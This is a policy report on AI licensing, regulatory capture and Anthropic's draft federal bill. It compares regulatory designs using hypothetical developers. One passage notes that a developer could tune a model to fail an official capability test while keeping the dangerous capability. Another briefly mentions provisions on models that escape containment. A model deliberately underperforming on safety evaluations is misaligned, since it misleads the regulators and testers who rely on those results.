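Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act:

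| Question | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may evaluate a developer? | Organisations that meet official requirements | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Would it override state frontier-AI laws? | Yes, with exceptions such as child safety | Much the same, but it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

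Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

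Hashim says the draft improved on FRONTIER in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the damage threshold came from California law, that courts could act quickly in an emergency, and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards.

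The draft partly followed the June framework, which listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard. But the framework also suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and it accepted federal override of state laws only in return for a regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

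By the strict test, the draft is good evidence that Anthropic tried to shape the law in its favour, but much weaker evidence that it succeeded. The company's views had some influence. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. But Congress has not adopted the draft, and public criticism pushed the company to promise changes. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that when Amodei called for federal regulation again in December, the proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

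### Which motive fits?

Large developers might support licensing because they want to keep rivals out, because they want weak rules, or because they believe advanced AI is dangerous enough to need strict rules. The table compares these explanations with what the companies did.

| What companies did | Keeping rivals out | Wanting weak rules | Believing the safety case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences in 2023 | Fits | Fits badly | Fits |
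| They proposed to spare small developers | Fits badly | Fits partly | Fits |
| Google and IBM opposed a new licensing agency | Fits badly | Fits | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 | Fits badly | Fits | Fits badly |
| Anthropic backed SB 53 and funded supporters of regulation | Unclear | Fits badly | Fits |
| Anthropic's draft made models hard to block | Fits badly | Fits | Fits badly |

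Of the possible motives for large developers' support for licensing, keeping rivals out explains the least. A company trying to do that should want broad duties that small firms can't afford, but large developers mostly asked for high thresholds or fought the bills. The explanation works better if the rivals are other well-funded laboratories, because a long approval process could badly hurt a newcomer like this report's hypothetical laboratory, even if the rule exempted every ordinary start-up.

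The hypothesis that large developers want weak rules explains most of their responses to actual bills. It also fits OpenAI's record in Europe, where the company argued to EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk, *Time* magazine reported in 2023. Altman asked Congress to require licences the following year. The hypothesis fits Anthropic least well, because the company spent $20 million to elect supporters of regulation and proposed federal duties that would apply to its own business.

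Anthropic may believe the safety case for regulation and still fear a government that has already restricted its models. Such a company could support public safety reports and independent tests but want a judge to approve any ban. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks this fear came to outweigh Anthropic's concern about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

### What policy experts told researchers

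Wei and colleagues looked for evidence of influence by interviewing AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or researchers, six with American civil society experts and four with experts in Europe. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

Most of the experts feared industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted companies were building regulatory barriers. One said such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars. The other said developers had not yet commercialized their products. That reason is now out of date, since Anthropic was preparing to go public by June 2026, according to The Next Web.

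In 15 interviews, experts said agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider, was an important channel of influence. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews and influence through universities in 10. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

The study can't show how common capture is. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly through contacts, gave them a list of possible channels of influence, and asked about harmful influence rather than influence that helped the public. The interviews also took place before the EU AI Act's duties for AI models or any of the American frontier laws applied. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against claiming that they had.

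Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identifying 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires a lighter touch. These are arguments against strict rules, so they fit corrosive capture much better than a campaign for licences.

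### Could a licence lead to capture later?

The critics' best argument is that AI licensing could lead to capture over time, even if the companies that asked for it in 2023 were sincere. Brookings describes how American broadcast licences came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The licences gave their holders economic power, which became political power, and the industry eventually got many of those duties weakened or removed. This left the public with little competition and little oversight.

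Lawmakers' dependence on industry makes capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than officials do. Lawmakers ask for expert help, and the experts often work for the companies lawmakers want to regulate. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* goes further and describes incumbents as often writing the rules.

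Even some opponents of a central AI regulator doubt that technology companies would be the main source of regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that these companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades. It presents lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies as an equal concern, because they could press a regulator to protect their work from AI.

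Supporters of licensing can reply that broadcast licences were scarce because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. An AI licence could let every developer that passes a test sell its models, without giving any of them a fixed share of the market.

They can also point out that many people who want binding rules have nothing to gain from a barrier against start-ups. In September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation asking Senate leaders for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. The signatories did not specifically ask for licences, but government standards would leave companies less room to write their own rules.

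Officials would still have discretion without a formal licence, as the restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. Mowshowitz argues that a legal mechanism open to quick challenge in court would be better than the current improvised one. The Brookings essay calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because it supports a new agency and enforceable standards and rejects only the licence. Its warning about later erosion also applies to those standards, since companies that can get a licence condition relaxed can also lobby the agency that sets the standards.

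## Which designs make the burden and the enforcement more even?

Legislators decide which companies a law covers, what its duties cost and who checks compliance. Several proposals would make one of these more even between large and small developers, usually by making another less even.

### Regulating the company

A law can apply to companies instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would extend to the company's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI as well as its released models.

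American regulators oversee many financial companies as a whole, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. For example, a careless developer could let a foreign government steal a secret training method, and a rule about released models would not cover that.

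This design makes coverage more even among large developers. A rival with $20 billion in revenue whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties in California, but the spending test would almost certainly cover it. The test would also cover the invented laboratory before its first sale, because the laboratory spends $1.8 billion a year. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as new. Companies would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangers they found.

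Small companies would have no burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, few enough for an authority to know each one well. A company could try to divide its research among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion threshold, but courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law.

A spending test exempts developers with little money, however dangerous their models. The hypothetical open-weight developer, with $80 million in revenue, would almost certainly be exempt. A law could instead cover any developer that meets either a spending test or a compute test, but that would bring back the arguments about how to count operations.

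### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger addresses the danger more directly. For example, duties could begin only when a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, regardless of the developer's size.

But someone has to measure the capability. Guha and colleagues point out that a developer could adjust a model to fail the official test while keeping the capability. A high score can also overstate a model's capability, because the test questions may have been in its training data.

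Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem in giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which happens if finding one triggers expensive duties. The public relies on large developers for much of what it knows about these risks, so this could leave everyone less informed. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider duties triggered by dangerous abilities that a model clearly shows, but they advise caution.

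The burden also depends on who pays for the tests. Suppose a full set costs $400,000. If developers pay, the fine-tuning firm spends a fifth of its annual revenue to learn that it has no duties, while the incumbent spends 0.002% of its revenue. A publicly funded laboratory could remove that burden and would leave developers with less control over the findings. But it couldn't test every model, so it would need a simple first filter, such as compute, to decide which ones to test.

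### Phasing in duties and fees

In the earlier example, a developer with a 10% profit margin had a reason to stay at $500 million in revenue, because growing past that would suddenly add $5 million a year in costs.

Suppose the cost instead rises evenly, from nothing at $500 million in revenue to $5 million at $1 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue then brings ten cents of profit and one cent of compliance costs, so growing always pays. At $530 million, the developer keeps $52.7 million after compliance, compared with $48 million under the sudden step. Phasing in removes the reason to stop growing as long as

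width of the phase-in > full yearly cost / profit margin

which here means a width of more than $50 million.

Real duties are harder to divide, since a developer can't usefully run part of a weapons test. But legislators can add duties one at a time as developers get larger. Guha and colleagues cite American securities law, which requires less disclosure from "smaller reporting companies". Medical device rules also have tiers, though even makers of the least risky devices must register and list them. An AI law could similarly require registration from small developers, a safety framework from larger ones and independent audits from the largest. Costs would still jump with each new duty, but by less than if the law imposed them all at once.

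Even a simple disclosure duty can be harder for small organisations to meet. Guha and colleagues report that when an executive order required US government agencies to list their uses of AI, large agencies complied more easily than small ones.

Fees are easier to scale. Suppose a testing programme examines 20 models a year at $3 million each, and the covered companies have a combined annual revenue of $120 billion. A charge of 0.05% of revenue would raise the necessary $60 million. The incumbent would pay $10 million, the open-weight developer $40,000 and the laboratory nothing. However, the testers would get a sixth of their budget from the incumbent, so they would lose income if they blocked its main product. Paying for the programme from general taxes would avoid this.

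Lower fees don't shorten delays, which can be much more expensive. The three-month review in the opening example cost the laboratory $450 million, 150 times a $3 million testing fee. A short legal deadline for the testers would therefore help the laboratory far more than a free test.

### Cloud companies, hosting sites and app stores

Officials can't watch every developer, but most developers depend on a much smaller number of companies for computing or distribution. Guha and colleagues describe proposals to make American cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Microsoft's 2023 plan would have required licences for data centres as well as large models.

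These checks would work well for large training runs in rented data centres. On Nvidia's A100 chips at full speed, the open-weight developer's run would have taken about 630,000 chip-weeks, or 25,000 chips for 25 weeks. A cloud company would notice that even from an unfamiliar customer. The insurance-claims firm's fine-tuning would have taken just over five chip-weeks, which would look like ordinary use. Cloud checks also miss developers with their own data centres, and Guha and colleagues expect the checks to become harder to carry out as capable models need less compute.

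Hosting sites can help get models trained abroad registered. A site could ask for a registration number before listing a model, much as Chinese app stores check filings. This would give foreign open-weight developers a reason to register.

If the law fines sites for hosting unregistered models, they may refuse too many models, and obscure developers would suffer most. Suppose a site earns $2 from an obscure model and faces a $10,000 fine if the model is unregistered. If there is a 0.1% chance that the model needed registration and officials notice, the expected fine is $10, so the site would lose money on average by hosting it. The site would still host a famous model that attracts thousands of users. The law could instead punish only hosts that ignore an official order to remove a model, but many people might download the model before the order arrives.

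### What a registry or licensing office can manage

If intermediaries sent every unfamiliar model to the authority, it would have even more entries to read, and Guha and colleagues warn that it might overlook the few models that pose serious risks. Developers may also make claims that officials can verify only through detailed audits. In 1994, for example, American government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the industry.

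Companies also redesign their products to escape rules. When the US restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell below the limit. Guha and colleagues point out that officials then have to decide whether the change serves the rule's purpose or defeats it. Officials face the same decision when a developer stops training just below a compute threshold.

Agencies that keep separate registries may also miss a problem that affects both hospitals and banks. A single registry would need an agency with authority over every use of AI, and the US has none. But a shared registry would give each model a fixed identity, so officials could tell when incident reports from different places involved the same model. Registration may also improve behaviour without an approval requirement. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to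 register.

A licensing office needs more staff, because it must also set standards, decide applications, monitor licence holders, withdraw licences and determine which updates require a new licence. The FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has started to explore plans that approve some future changes in advance. This could help small developers in particular, since they would have fewer applications to pay for. But most medical devices have a defined purpose that officials can test, whereas developers of general models can't foresee everything people will do with them.

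### Licensed private regulators

Governments could hand much of this work to private companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every covered company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the result.

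Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark apply this to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which developers of frontier models, open-weight or closed, must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license only testers whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such weapons.

This could make enforcement more even, because the government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 developers. Small developers would then be less likely to escape notice. A regulator licensed in several countries could also save a small exporter from satisfying different methods in each one. But developers pay for the service, and part of the price would probably be fixed, so the burden would still be heavier for small developers unless the government subsidised them.

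Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers can't support a competitive market of regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Five leading laboratories might not be enough either. The design therefore seems better suited to the many small developers than to the few frontier laboratories.

A regulator might also be lenient with developers to win their business. Hadfield and Clark compare this risk to the one posed by credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis. Large developers would probably benefit most. A regulator could lose half its income if an incumbent left, but would lose little if the fine-tuning firm did.

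### Oversight in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which Ball also wrote, proposes voluntary private oversight. A developer that meets a licensed body's safety standards and passes a yearly audit gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its users cause by misusing its models. The protection doesn't cover statutory claims, such as consumer protection claims, and a developer loses it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

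A voluntary scheme imposes no burden on firms that stay out, but the protection it offers from lawsuits is worth much more to rich companies. Suppose every developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit over misuse. Protection saves a large developer $10 million a year on average. A small firm with $1 million in assets can't lose more than $1 million, so protection saves it only $10,000 a year. If certification costs $500,000, the large developer joins and the small firm doesn't. The scheme therefore tends to miss the firms that lawsuits deter least.

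The proposal allows separate private bodies for start-ups and for open-weight developers. According to the proposal, open-weight developers are especially exposed to lawsuits because a court could always point to stronger safeguards that a closed developer could have used. Open-weight developers have little control over a model after its release, so a private body would have to set different standards for them or turn them away.

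If the government withdraws a private body's licence, all its clients lose their protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body. But a careful start-up could also lose its protection because the body it uses failed to supervise a much larger client.

States have begun to adopt versions of this idea. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier version of California's SB 813, which would have offered protection from some liability but did not pass that year. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed a later version in September 2026, along with a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, starting January 1, for independent assessments of AI.

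An Ohio bill summarised by BillTrack50 would have courts presume that developers are not liable for systems verified by a licensed organisation, unless the other side proves otherwise. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns for this model. A Minnesota bill would license the verifiers. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether the state should set up such a system.

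A voluntary scheme that offers no legal protection mainly benefits a developer's reputation. That could help an unknown start-up more than Google, if the start-up can afford the assessment.

### Two designs applied to the four developers

In the example of the invented developers, a company rule requires any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to publish a safety framework and report regularly to the authority, which costs $5 million a year.

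A checkpoint rule instead requires developers to register every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and wait up to 30 days for a publicly run test. Cloud companies and hosting sites may offer only registered models. Registration costs $50,000 in staff time, and registered developers pay 0.05% of their revenue towards the tests. The table assumes one new model a year from each developer that trains its own.

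| Developer | Company rule | Checkpoint rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large incumbent | Covered; $5 million, or 0.025% of revenue | Covered; $10.05 million, or 0.05% of revenue |
| Well-funded laboratory | Covered; $5 million, or 0.28% of yearly spending | Covered; $50,000, plus $150 million spent during the wait |
| Small fine-tuning firm | Exempt | Exempt, but may have to replace its underlying model |
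| Open-weight developer abroad | Exempt | Covered; $90,000, or 0.11% of revenue |

The company rule is cheap and easy to enforce because the authority deals with only two companies. But it does not cover a freely downloadable model that took 60% as much compute as the laboratory's model.

The checkpoint rule applies to that model and gives its developer a reason to cooperate. If the developer still refuses, the fine-tuning firm can no longer run the model in the cloud. The firm is formally exempt from the rule, but rebuilding its product on another model might cost it $100,000, or 5% of its revenue.

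The laboratory has by far the largest cost under the checkpoint rule, and nearly all of it comes from the wait. Most of that cost would disappear if the testers could start on an almost finished version during the last month of training. With that change, the checkpoint rule seems better at controlling dangerous models. The company rule is better at showing officials what happens inside large developers, and a legislature could adopt both rules.

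### When small developers catch up

Some unevenness may be justified, because the risks are uneven too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that new abilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier, where society is least prepared for them. Watching a few leading companies also shows the government early what many other people will soon be able to do. On this view, a law should exempt the insurance-claims firm because its model adds little danger, whether or not the firm could afford to comply.

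As training gets cheaper, a law that covers only the largest developers will apply to the first company to build a dangerous model but not to the small companies that build one later.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer." If only a manageable number of smaller firms made such models, a second set of company rules might work for a while. After that, governments might consider strict limits on who can possess or use powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

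A legislature could also plan for small developers to catch up. Once official tests found a dangerous ability in a frontier model, the law could require the same safeguards for every later model with that ability, whoever trained it. Closed developers could comply by filtering requests and monitoring use. Open-weight developers couldn't stop users from removing the safeguards, so the requirement would effectively ban them from releasing the model.
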